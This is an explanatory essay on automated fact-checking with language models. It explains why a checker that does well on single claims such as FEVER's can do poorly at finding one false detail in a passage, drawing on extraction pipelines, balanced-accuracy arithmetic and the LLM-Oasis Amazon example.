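# Why checking single claims differs from finding a false detail in a credible passage

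## The two tasks and the argument that connects them

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether statements agree with reliable sources. Researchers usually divide the work into stages: picking out statements worth checking, retrieving evidence about them, and reaching a verdict. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for one or more of these stages. Language models also write much of the text that now needs checking, and they write it in paragraphs, while many of the best-known test collections consist of single sentences.

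That mismatch separates two tasks. In claim verification, the checker receives one claim, a statement that can be true or false and is short enough to check on its own, along with some evidence or a collection of documents to search. It then decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. In passage-level evaluation, the checker receives a passage, several connected sentences presented as one text, and decides whether it contains any factual error. The checker need not say where the error is. A single false detail in an otherwise accurate passage, called an embedded falsehood, is enough to make the passage inaccurate. A factuality evaluator is a system that does either task, often using a language model.

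### FEVER and the checking of single claims

The model example of claim verification is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a collection of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues presented in *FEVER* (2018). They sampled sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators turned each sentence into short, single-fact claims about the page's subject, then altered those claims in six ways: rephrasing them, negating them, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making them more specific, and making them more general. "Barack Obama toured the UK" could become "Barack Obama visited France", or a claim that Obama had never been to the UK. Some of these changes leave a true claim true and others do not, so annotators labelled every claim in a separate round, knowing which page it came from but not which sentence.

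The annotators had three labels: supported, refuted, and not enough information. For the first two, they also recorded the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label, and a system gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returns correct evidence. Some claims require more than one sentence of evidence. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States, a checker needs one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

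The labels describe a claim's relation to Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. They were also strict about what counts as refutation. The claim "Shakira is Canadian" should get the label "not enough information" even when the evidence says she is Colombian, since a person can hold two citizenships.

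FEVER's claims come without context. The guidelines banned pronouns and stand-ins such as "the country", so each claim names its own subject, and the average claim is about nine words long. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) says the three-label scheme has been standard since FEVER, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) traces the usual sequence of steps in claim verification to FEVER as well. Later collections used scientific findings or claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, but still paired each claim with evidence.

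A FEVER score combines two abilities, finding evidence and judging it. Thorne and colleagues' first system got 31.87% of answers right when correct evidence was required and 50.91% when it was not. In 58% of the 961 failures they examined, the system had found no correct evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated the two abilities using a nine-billion-parameter open-weights model and 293 claims from FEVER and two other collections. When they made the evidence easy to find, one search returned all the evidence needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. Nearly all the remaining errors on those claims arose after the search.

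### The Amazon passage

Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Mirage?*, built a collection called LLM-Oasis for passage-level evaluation. One of their examples, slightly reworded, shows both tasks at once. It starts from five true claims:

1. The Amazon rainforest is also called Amazonia.
2. The Amazon rainforest is a moist broadleaf forest.
3. The Amazon rainforest covers most of the Amazon basin.
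4. The Amazon rainforest extends into nine countries.
5. Brazil contains 60% of the rainforest.

Scirè and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, extract claims like these from Wikipedia and falsify one of them. Here it replaced the fifth. Alone, the false claim looks like this:

> Most of the Amazon rainforest lies in Peru.

Set beside a sentence that gives Brazil 60%, the claim fails on simple arithmetic, because the other eight countries have only 40% to share. (Peru's actual share is about 13%.) Inside a passage, the same falsehood looks like this:

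> The Amazon rainforest, also called Amazonia, is a moist broadleaf forest that covers most of the Amazon basin. It extends into nine countries, and most of it lies in Peru.

Four of the five claims are still true. The sentences flow naturally, and Peru is one of the nine countries. GPT-4 had instructions to make the error subtle, without using crude negations or changing names, dates or numbers. The Peru example seems to break the rule about names.

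Scirè and colleagues define the two tasks formally. In claim verification, a checker receives a claim *c* and a piece of evidence *e*, and answers True if *e* supports *c* and False otherwise. In passage-level evaluation, it receives a passage *t*, and answers False if *t* contains any inaccuracy and True otherwise. The correct answer is False for both the Peru claim and the Peru passage, and True for both once Brazil's 60% is restored. The claim also comes with the evidence that settles it, while for the passage the checker has to rely on its own knowledge or on search results. A lower score on passages could therefore reflect missing evidence as well as the difficulty of reading a passage.

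### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A checker can err by missing a false item or by flagging a true one. Sensitivity is the share of false items it flags, and specificity is the share of true items it leaves unflagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when one kind of item outnumbers the other. In FEVER's training set, a program that answered "supported" every time would be right on about 55% of the claims.

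*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for two automated judges that looked for violations in 1,000 items, 83 of which contained one. The table uses "false" in place of "violating" and adds a third checker that never flags anything.

| Checker | False, flagged | False, missed | True, flagged | True, unflagged | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
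|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 20 | 133 | 784 | 84.7% | 75.9% | 85.5% | 80.7% |
| Judge B | 47 | 36 | 69 | 848 | 89.5% | 56.6% | 92.5% | 74.6% |
| Never flags | 0 | 83 | 0 | 917 | 91.7% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The useless checker ranks first on plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy ranks it last, at 50%, the same as guessing, and would do so at any prevalence (the share of items that contain an error). But balanced accuracy leaves out other things a user might care about, such as how many flags are correct. Only 63 of Judge A's 196 flags are. Percentages on FEVER and LLM-Oasis are also not directly comparable, because FEVER's test set has three equally common labels, so guessing scores about 33% rather than 50%.

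### Five premises

One would naturally expect a checker that does well on single claims to do well on passages too, and researchers have acted on something close to that expectation. *TRUE* (2022), a study of automatic methods for judging whether a text is consistent with a source, included FEVER's claims in its test material, counting supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) used single-claim checking to score passages. It split biographies written by language models into short statements of one fact each, checked every statement against Wikipedia, and reported the supported share, or factual precision. The Peru passage would score four out of five. The study found whole sentences too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

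Spelled out, the argument runs as follows. A passage is a set of claims, the checker is good at claims, and so it will notice when one of the claims in a passage is false. For that to follow, five things have to hold:

1. One can take claims out of a passage without changing what they say.
2. Error rates that are small per claim stay small per passage.
3. A checker judges a statement the same way whatever surrounds it.
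4. A checker that recognises a falsehood reports it.
5. A passage is accurate whenever each of its claims is true.

The argument also assumes that the falsehoods in the passages are no subtler than those in the claim test. Different systems depend on different premises. If a system splits the passage and checks each claim separately, the surrounding text is unlikely to interfere, but the result depends heavily on how cleanly the claims can be separated and how the verdicts are combined. A language model that reads the whole passage avoids the splitting, but it has to keep the surrounding text from distorting its judgement and then report the errors it detects.

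A claim often needs only a small edit to make sense outside its passage. In "It extends into nine countries", for example, "it" needs to become the name of the forest. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, require the rewritten sentence to make sense on its own and to be true under the same conditions as the original in its passage. In their training data, drawn from Wikipedia, annotators judged that 31% of sentences met this standard unchanged and another 60% could meet it after simple edits. Choi and colleagues had chosen material that suited the task, leaving out plot summaries, and had found news and literary prose much harder in a pilot study. Their standard also covers only what a sentence asserts. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup and hears that its best result was reaching the 2018 final, the answer implies "no", but a valid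 rewrite may lose that implication.

A checker that is right about 95 claims in 100 may still be unreliable on a passage of five. Min and colleagues built an automatic version of their method that estimated a model's factual precision with an error below 2%. But that figure is for an average over many claims, where wrongly accepting a false claim can offset wrongly rejecting a true one. Errors don't offset each other this way in a yes-or-no verdict on one passage.

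The surrounding text should make no difference, because whether most of the forest lies in Peru depends on the forest and the border, and the sentence about nine countries changes neither. The same evidence refutes the claim in both settings, and a language model has the same training in both. Context might even help. Thorne and colleagues worried about claims such as "David Beckham was with United", because on Wikipedia "United" can be a football club or an airline. A passage about football would make clear which one was meant.

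A checker can recognise a falsehood and still fail to report it, even when it has only one statement to judge and one verdict to give. One FEVER claim denies that Labor Day can honour what workers have contributed to the country. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested found the sentence that refutes this claim, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic consistency check found no support for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". Across the three collections, 34 claims that should have been labelled supported or refuted ended up as "not enough information", and in 18 of those cases the model had reached a definite verdict before the program's rules overturned it. These look like faults in the system around the judgement that an engineer could fix, and it is still reasonable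 to expect a checker asked only for a verdict to give the one it has reached.

The last premise follows from elementary logic. Anyone who asserts five things together has said something false only if at least one of the five is false. Scirè and colleagues use this as the final step of their checker, which passes a text if every claim extracted from it passes and otherwise rejects it. Min and colleagues likewise treat a long text as many pieces of information, each either supported or not and all equally important. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their method, keeps those assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because the facts in them tend to be specific and beyond dispute. The Amazon passage is similar in that respect, and restoring Brazil's 60% in place of Peru would leave nothing in it to correct.

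## Taking a claim out of its passage

The first premise is that one can take claims out of a passage without changing what they mean. In a single-claim test, the people who built the test have already taken them out. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave language models 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Each claim came with its speaker, its date and a packet of evidence containing both relevant findings and items written for other claims. The researchers also chose the mix of labels, adding extra claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. The models only had to read and decide, but one with nine billion parameters was right on only 186 of the 300 claims. When the researchers removed the relevant findings from the packets, the systems still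 reached verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims.

Someone has to make the same preparations for a passage. For the Peru version of the Amazon passage, the work divides like this:

| Decision | In a single-claim test | For the Amazon passage |
|---|---|---|
| Which statement to check | The test supplies it | The checker has to find five claims in two sentences |
| How to word it | Annotators wrote it to stand alone | The checker has to put the forest's name into "most of it lies in Peru" |
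| What evidence to use | The test often supplies it, or names the collection to search | The checker has to look up how much of the forest each country contains |
| How many items are false | The test's makers fix the proportion | The checker doesn't know whether any of the five claims is false |

### FActScore and SAFE

FActScore (2023) and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) set the pattern for checking claims automatically. Both split a text into pieces, collect evidence for each piece and judge the pieces one at a time.

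FActScore has a language model extract one-fact statements, or "atomic facts", from each sentence of a passage. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and about 35 per biography. A model then compares each fact with text from Wikipedia. From the Amazon passage, FActScore might extract "Most of it lies in Peru", because the procedure has no separate step for replacing "it". *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film. Even with the title, *The Devil's Advocate*, restored, FActScore could misjudge the claim because it consulted a single Wikipedia page. The page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't name the film's director, though the page on the film does.

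SAFE added the missing step and several others. After splitting each sentence into claims, it has a model rewrite each claim to stand alone, using the whole answer as context. It then checks whether the claim is relevant to the user's question, searches Google for evidence (five times by default, with each query taking earlier results into account) and judges the claim. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

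All this takes a lot of computing. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *FaStfact* that SAFE needs *N* + (3 + *q*)*M* calls to a language model and *qM* searches for a text with *N* sentences, *M* claims and *q* searches per claim. The Amazon passage has two sentences and five claims, so at five searches per claim SAFE would make 42 model calls and 25 searches. FActScore would make seven model calls and no web searches. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost about 50 cents per response.

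The extra work improved the verdicts. Zhao and colleagues asked three people with full internet access to judge 786 atomic facts from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70.0% of the facts, SAFE on 84.5%, and their own method, BAFE, on 89.3%. BAFE checks each fact against Wikipedia first, then rewrites and googles only the ones that fail. But these figures cover facts that a program had already extracted, and an extracted fact can get the right verdict even if it misstates what the passage said.

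### How extraction changes the question

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) require, among other things, that each extracted claim follow from the text (entailment) and that the claims together capture everything in it that can be checked (coverage). Without entailment, extraction can produce a false claim from a true text. Incomplete coverage can hide an error, because the extracted claims may all be true even though the text is false. For example, if a passage falsely says that most of the Amazon rainforest lies in Peru, the claim "Part of the Amazon rainforest lies in Peru" follows from it and is true, so a checker given only this claim will pass the passage.

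An unresolved pronoun or vague noun can lead a checker to reject a true claim or accept a false one. A search for "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" may find nothing definite, so the checker may reject a true statement. But if the passage had credited Hackford with somebody else's film, the same wording could hide the error, since Hackford did direct films. Filling in the reference can also introduce errors. In one answer that Metropolitansky and Larson examined, "these technologies" meant digital health tools such as mobile apps, but the extracted claim gave the phrase a different meaning. Some facts also depend on earlier ones. Min and colleagues' annotators put about 14% of the facts in biographies by InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in a separate "irrelevant" category, mostly because they depended on an earlier fact that was unsupported.

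When an extractor drops a condition, the resulting claim is usually false. Suppose a writer says that if interest rates were the main motive, the company would have borrowed in March. An extractor may turn this into "Interest rates were the main motive." The writer never asserted that and may go on to argue the opposite, so a checker that refutes the claim attributes the extractor's error to the writer. Dropping a condition can also hide an error. "The drug is safe if taken with alcohol" may be dangerously wrong, while the extracted claim "The drug is safe" passes the check.

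A claim can lose its circumstances and causes in much the same way. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulation. "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own. But Smith may oppose regulation in health care, and a search that finds this would count against a true sentence. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, report a real case. An answer about the challenges of navigating a rainforest included unpredictable weather, which can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore, a 2024 pipeline designed to extract only checkable claims, turned this into "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and marked it unsupported.

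Dropping a qualifier more often hides a falsehood than creates one, because the remaining claim is usually weaker. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes guidelines for grading extracted claims, which accept "The Fed raised interest rates in March" as a faithful simplification of a sentence that puts the rise at 0.25%. The simplified claim does follow from the sentence, but if the rise was really 0.5%, the claim is still true and the error is lost unless another claim includes the figure. The same guidelines reject splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists", which are both true whatever year James was born. Dropping "some" from "Some critics disliked the Eiffel Tower", however, makes the claim stronger and may create a falsehood.

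Splitting a statement can also lose the connection between its pieces. Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the pieces covered the original statement. It accepted "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical" as covering the statement that music can release dopamine, but the two pieces together don't imply it. If the writer had named a brain chemical that music has no effect on, the statement would be false and both pieces would still be true.

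When a claim is missed, the only possible error is that a falsehood goes unchecked. When Wan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash look for claims that VeriScore had overlooked, the missing claims came to between 9.5% and 18.7% of the number extracted, depending on which model had written the text. SAFE's relevance check discarded the definition of *a priori* knowledge from an answer about *a priori* knowledge. Because SAFE works sentence by sentence, it can also miss claims that no single sentence states. One answer described a two-step procedure for moderating products sold online, and SAFE never extracted the claim that there were two steps. Wan and colleagues judged 39 of the 57 claims from one SAFE run to be faulty, but the run covered a single answer, and many of the faults were repetitions, which waste effort without distorting anything.

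Metropolitansky and Larson also measured how often missing context changes a verdict. They used 49,791 claims that four methods had extracted from answers by Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. For each claim, GPT-4o wrote a second version with as much of the original context as possible. The researchers then searched for evidence on both versions and had both judged. Depending on the extraction method and the search engine, 6.5% to 8.2% of claims passed as extracted but failed with the added context, so the missing context may have hidden an error. Another 4.4% to 5.9% failed as extracted but passed with the added context.

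In a further 7% to 10% of cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one. For example, a page about a building designer called John Miller might support "Miller has been described as an architect", when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. These rates probably include some false alarms, because it is harder to find support for a longer claim, and "not supported" can mean that the search failed. They also exclude some errors made in extracting claims, because the researchers had already removed claims that didn't follow from the text.

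### Four newer pipelines

Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, tries to prevent these mistakes. It reads each sentence with its neighbours, removes opinion and speculation, and checks for ambiguous words or grammar. If it finds any, it extracts claims only when the context settles the meaning. In tests with GPT-4o, 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from the text, compared with 96.6% of SAFE's and 89.1% of those from DnD, a method that splits and rewrites in one step. With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had complete context or were unharmed by missing context, slightly more than SAFE's 78.2%.

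If Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity, it drops the whole sentence, including the parts that are clear. For example, it dropped the list item "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018" because Taniguchi could have made either the announcement or the project, so the date went unchecked. Claimify captured 87.6% of the checkable details in the test sentences, about the same as SAFE and far more than VeriScore's 56.1%. But the comparison excluded the sentences that Claimify had dropped as ambiguous, where it would have missed the most.

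FaStFact, Wan and colleagues' pipeline, extracts claims from long stretches of text, up to a whole answer at a time. This reduces repetition and can help the extractor find claims that span several sentences. The model also gives an immediate verdict on each claim, and the program searches the web only when the model's confidence is low. It then uses whole pages, averaging about 7,000 words, while earlier pipelines relied on search-result snippets of about 24 words. One test claim was that the global smartphone market grew by 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets contained scattered growth figures, and it returned "not enough evidence". FaStFact found a table of annual sales and correctly refuted the claim.

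Wan and colleagues compared the pipelines on 400 long answers, using a score that combines the supported share of claims with the number of claims. Human annotation gave an average of 0.792. FaStFact came closest with 0.780, while VeriScore (0.899) and SAFE (0.960) considerably overstated the answers' accuracy. FaStFact also processed about a ninth as much text as SAFE. However, the annotators produced the human scores by correcting FaStFact's output, which favours FaStFact. They left about 15 claims per answer unchanged and added about two that FaStFact had missed.

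VeriFastScore, from Rajendhran and colleagues, extracts and judges all the claims in a single pass. The older pipeline, VeriScore, needs about 60 calls and 100 seconds for a typical 14-sentence answer. VeriFastScore, a small Llama model trained on VeriScore's output, is 6.6 times as fast. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, but this measures only agreement, so a mistake that both make counts as a success. A manual review of 401 claims from 21 answers found that VeriFastScore had invented none of them but had missed claims in 29% of the answers.

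The newest of the four, *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), groups claims about the same subject. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges the group directly. Otherwise, it searches and uses the results for the whole group. For the Amazon passage, one good search could serve all five claims.

The table compares EAVer with older pipelines and with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, used without search. Macro-F1 averages a checker's performance on supported and unsupported claims, so the more common kind doesn't dominate. False support is the share of unsupported claims that the checker wrongly accepts.

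| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore data | False support, VeriFastScore data | Macro-F1, FaStFact data | False support, FaStFact data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8% | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4% | 55.5% | 60.9% | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6% | 38.3% | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 73.4% | 41.6% | 74.1% | 35.9% |
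| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 65.1% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 42.1% |

EAVer's macro-F1 was 2.9 points above the best earlier search-based system on the first collection and 4.7 points above it on the second. It used about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore. It still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims in both collections, and on the first it accepted slightly more than VeriFastScore did. Some of the apparent errors on the first collection may be due to wrong labels, because those labels came from VeriScore, whereas people checked the labels in the second.

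### What single-claim collections test

Even a perfectly extracted claim may require reasoning that the usual tests rarely involve. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied LLMAggreFact, which pools nine collections of claims paired with documents. They had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, reason step by step through 30,400 examples, kept the 24,100 in which it reached the correct label, and reviewed 1,000 by hand to identify the main kinds of reasoning. By far the most common was finding a passage that directly stated or contradicted the claim. Step-by-step verification was rare, at about 0.9% even in the collection that used it most. Combining information from several places was uncommon overall, though about half the examples in one collection of news summaries required it.

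This kind of matching can fail when a document and a claim state the same fact in different units. A specialised checker with seven billion parameters rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C when given a document that puts the boiling point at 212°F. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mostly reflect an ability to find relevant text and compare it with the claim. Their method may exaggerate the point, because they discarded the 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, and those could well include the ones that need more complicated reasoning.

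Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested for a shortcut in checking claims. A claim often asserts several things, which they call constraints, and a careful checker accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them. A checker using the shortcut tests only the most prominent constraint. For example, one claim says that Brazil contains most of the Amazon rainforest, more than twice as much as the other eight countries combined. The prominent part is true, because Brazil has 60%, but the rest is false, because 60% is only one and a half times the other countries' 40%. False claims in standard tests usually get the prominent part wrong, as in "Most of the Amazon rainforest lies in Peru", so both checkers reject them and the tests don't reveal the shortcut.

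To separate the two, Liu and colleagues built false claims in which the prominent part was true. They started from true claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts, and used GPT-5-mini to break the evidence into simple observations, relationships between observations, and conclusions. They corrupted a relationship or a conclusion, left all the observations intact, and had people remove faulty examples. This gave about 200 hard false claims in each of the three areas. In every area, all eight commercial models they tested rejected fewer of these than of the ordinary false claims. The drops ranged from 2 points, which is within sampling error, to 27.

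The results for claims about charts show why rejections alone can mislead. The balanced accuracies below follow from the other columns.

| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | Hard false claims rejected | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% | 81.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
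| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% | 73.7% | 67.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems much better than Gemini 3.0 Flash at catching the hard claims, but it also rejects almost half of the true ones, and the two are level on balanced accuracy. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude from other experiments that the models differ mainly in how readily they reject a claim.

The models mostly had difficulty combining facts. Giving them the individual observations did not consistently improve accuracy. Adding the relationships between the observations helped, and adding the conclusions as well brought accuracy close to perfect for clinical trials and tables. This is a problem for decomposition, because an extractor that produces only simple observations would turn one of these false claims into a list of true ones.

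### What splitting is good for

Still, there is a strong case for splitting a passage into claims. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a system for answering financial questions, points out that when a checker judges a whole answer as one unit, an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in a well-supported narrative. A checker given a list of claims has to look at every statement on the list, including the dull ones. Splitting can also improve the search for evidence. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a study of numerical claims, it helped most with claims that had conflicting evidence, apparently because asking about each part separately retrieved better evidence for claims that were only partly correct.

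Other results are less encouraging. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It found that splitting improved accuracy when each piece came with its own matching evidence, but didn't reliably help, and sometimes did harm, when every piece came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

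There is no obvious point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more. "California and New York banned plastic bags" contains a claim about each state, but one could also extract "California exists". *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers don't necessarily do best with the smallest pieces, and describes a program trained to choose a size that suits the checker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees the pieces preserve the truth of the whole.

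To counter the shortcut they had identified, Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to split each claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence supported every part. The model then caught more of the hard false claims but also rejected more of the true ones, and it never did as well on the hard claims as on the ordinary ones.

Apart from accuracy, another reason to split a passage is to show an editor what to correct. A single verdict of "false" on the Peru passage leaves the editor with two sentences to investigate, while a list with one failed claim identifies the error and the evidence the checker relied on. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* leaves open whether such lists help journalists find the disputed part of a claim or just give them more to read.

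## From errors per claim to errors per passage

Even if an extractor captures every claim in a passage intact, the checker still has to judge all of them correctly. The second premise is that a small error rate per claim stays small per passage. LLM-Oasis, the collection containing the Amazon example, allows a fairly direct test because Scirè and colleagues made single claims and whole passages from the same Wikipedia text and gave both to the same models.

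### Building the collection

Scirè and colleagues took a five-sentence passage from each of about 80,000 of the most visited pages on English Wikipedia. They used one long prompt to have GPT-4 list the claims in the passage (8.4 on average), falsify the most relevant one, and write a true and a false version of the passage. The true version paraphrased the original, so that a model couldn't succeed just by recalling Wikipedia's wording. They instructed GPT-4 to keep the false version as close as possible to the true one, apart from the error. This produced 81,275 pairs and cost about $2,000.

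Unlike the Peru example, an example about protecting the skin at work follows the ban on changing names, dates and numbers. The claim that plants are biological agents was changed to say they are chemical agents, and the false passage warns of "chemical agents like plants". But the annotators' guidelines include one pair in which Brad Pitt replaces Billy Bob Thornton and another that only inserts "not", so some errors in the collection may be cruder than the prompt was meant to produce. The paired texts don't match perfectly either, since only the true version of the skin example mentions animals.

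Five linguists checked 1,750 items from each step. They accepted 96.8% of the extracted claims and 98.6% of the falsifications, but only about 90% of the rewritten texts, some of which had lost details. One failed falsification changed "authored" to "wrote", which left the claim true. For the test set of roughly 2,000 items, Scirè and colleagues kept only material in which no linguist found a fault. The linguists could always see the original claims, so their work doesn't show how well a person would do on the passage test.

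Half the passages in the passage test are false. The claim test uses the falsified claims and their originals, with the true paraphrase as evidence. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase from the claims, so a model can usually answer by comparing two short texts.

### The scores

The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the systems. Qwen, Phi and Llama are open-weights models from Alibaba, Microsoft and Meta.

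| System | Passages, no evidence | Passages, retrieved evidence | Single claims, correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.8% | 54.7% | 84.9% |
| Phi-4 | 57.2% | 57.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.2% | 58.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuned system | – | 69.2% | 93.3% |

Every system did far better on single claims than on passages, and asking for an explanation before the verdict widened the gap. It raised GPT-4o's score on claims to 93.9% and Phi-4's to 92.7%, but on passages without evidence it left Phi-4 at 57.9% and lowered Llama's score to 57.5%.

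Scirè and colleagues built the fine-tuned system themselves. It uses three small models to extract the claims, retrieve evidence and compare each claim with that evidence. Its lead over GPT-4o on passages is so small that it could be due to chance, and it had the advantage of training on millions of examples from the same collection.

Nearly all the language models were strongly biased towards calling passages factual, although the prompt specified that a single inaccuracy was enough to fail a passage. Phi-4 was the exception, but it was hardly more accurate.

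### The effect of number alone

Some of the drop comes from having more claims to judge. The fine-tuned system was right on 93.3% of single claims. If it is equally accurate on true and false claims, and its errors are independent, it has a 0.933⁸, or 57%, chance of judging all eight claims in a true passage correctly. Any error would produce a false alarm.

The checker clears a passage with one falsehood only if it misses the falsehood and also clears the seven true claims. The chance of that is 0.067 × 0.933⁷, or about 4%, so the checker flags 96% of such passages. That 96% includes the nearly 3% of passages where it misses the falsehood but wrongly flags a true claim. Balanced accuracy is the average of 57% and 96%, or about 77%.

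The same calculation shows how quickly false alarms accumulate as passages get longer. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied had about 35 claims each.

| Claims in passage | True passages cleared | Passages with one falsehood flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 5 | 71% | 95% | 83% |
| 8 | 57% | 96% | 77% |
| 35 | 9% | 99% | 54% |

There is a general formula. Let *s* be the checker's specificity on single claims, *b* its balanced accuracy on single claims, and *n* the number of claims in a passage. If at most one claim is false, balanced accuracy on passages is

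½ + *s*ⁿ⁻¹ × (*b* − ½).

Each extra claim therefore multiplies the checker's margin over guessing by its specificity, *s*. Sensitivity affects the single-claim score, *b*, but its effect does not compound as claims are added. Two checkers that both score 93.3% on single claims can therefore score very differently on passages. A checker that clears 99% of true claims and catches 87.6% of false ones would score 90% on eight-claim passages, while one with those two rates reversed would score 67%. To clear nine out of ten true passages of this length, a checker can flag at most about 1.3% of true claims.

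The fine-tuned system's actual score on passages, 69.2%, is about 7.5 points below the calculated 77%. A small rise in the error rate per claim could account for the gap. If the rate rose from 6.7% to 10% when the system had to extract the claims and find the evidence itself, the formula would give 69%.

The formula matches GPT-4o's score even more closely, but only by coincidence. An error rate of 10.5% per claim gives 68% accuracy on eight-claim passages, which is what GPT-4o scored with retrieved evidence. But GPT-4o read each passage whole, and its errors don't fit the formula. Compounding would have made it accept only 41% of true passages and flag 95% of false ones, whereas it wrongly accepted false passages more often than it wrongly flagged true ones. Compounding may explain much of the fine-tuned system's drop, but it can't explain why models that read whole passages accept so many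 false ones.

### How far the assumptions hold

The calculation assumes that the extractor finds every claim and preserves its meaning, which the pipelines in the previous section often failed to do. It also assumes the same error rate for every claim. The claim test can't confirm this, because it includes only the original and falsified versions of one claim per passage. GPT-4 had to choose the most relevant claim, so the test leaves out the other seven or so.

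The surrounding claims may be easier to check. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If the same holds for Wikipedia passages, the system would wrongly flag fewer of the surrounding claims than the calculation assumes, and more than 57% of true passages would pass the check.

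It is also doubtful that the checker's errors are independent. The claims in a passage share a subject and often the same evidence, so a checker that is wrong about one is probably more likely to be wrong about another. When errors cluster, fewer passages contain one. Suppose the error rate is 1% per claim in half the passages and 12.4% in the other half. The average is still 6.7%, but the checker clears 63% of true eight-claim passages. If all the errors on true claims fell in the same few passages, it could clear as many as 93%.

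Real errors seem to be unevenly spread. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated checker had accepted and found five errors. The error rate was 27.3% among claims that a second automated judge had disputed and 2.2% among claims chosen at random. One error, a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, appeared in two different answers.

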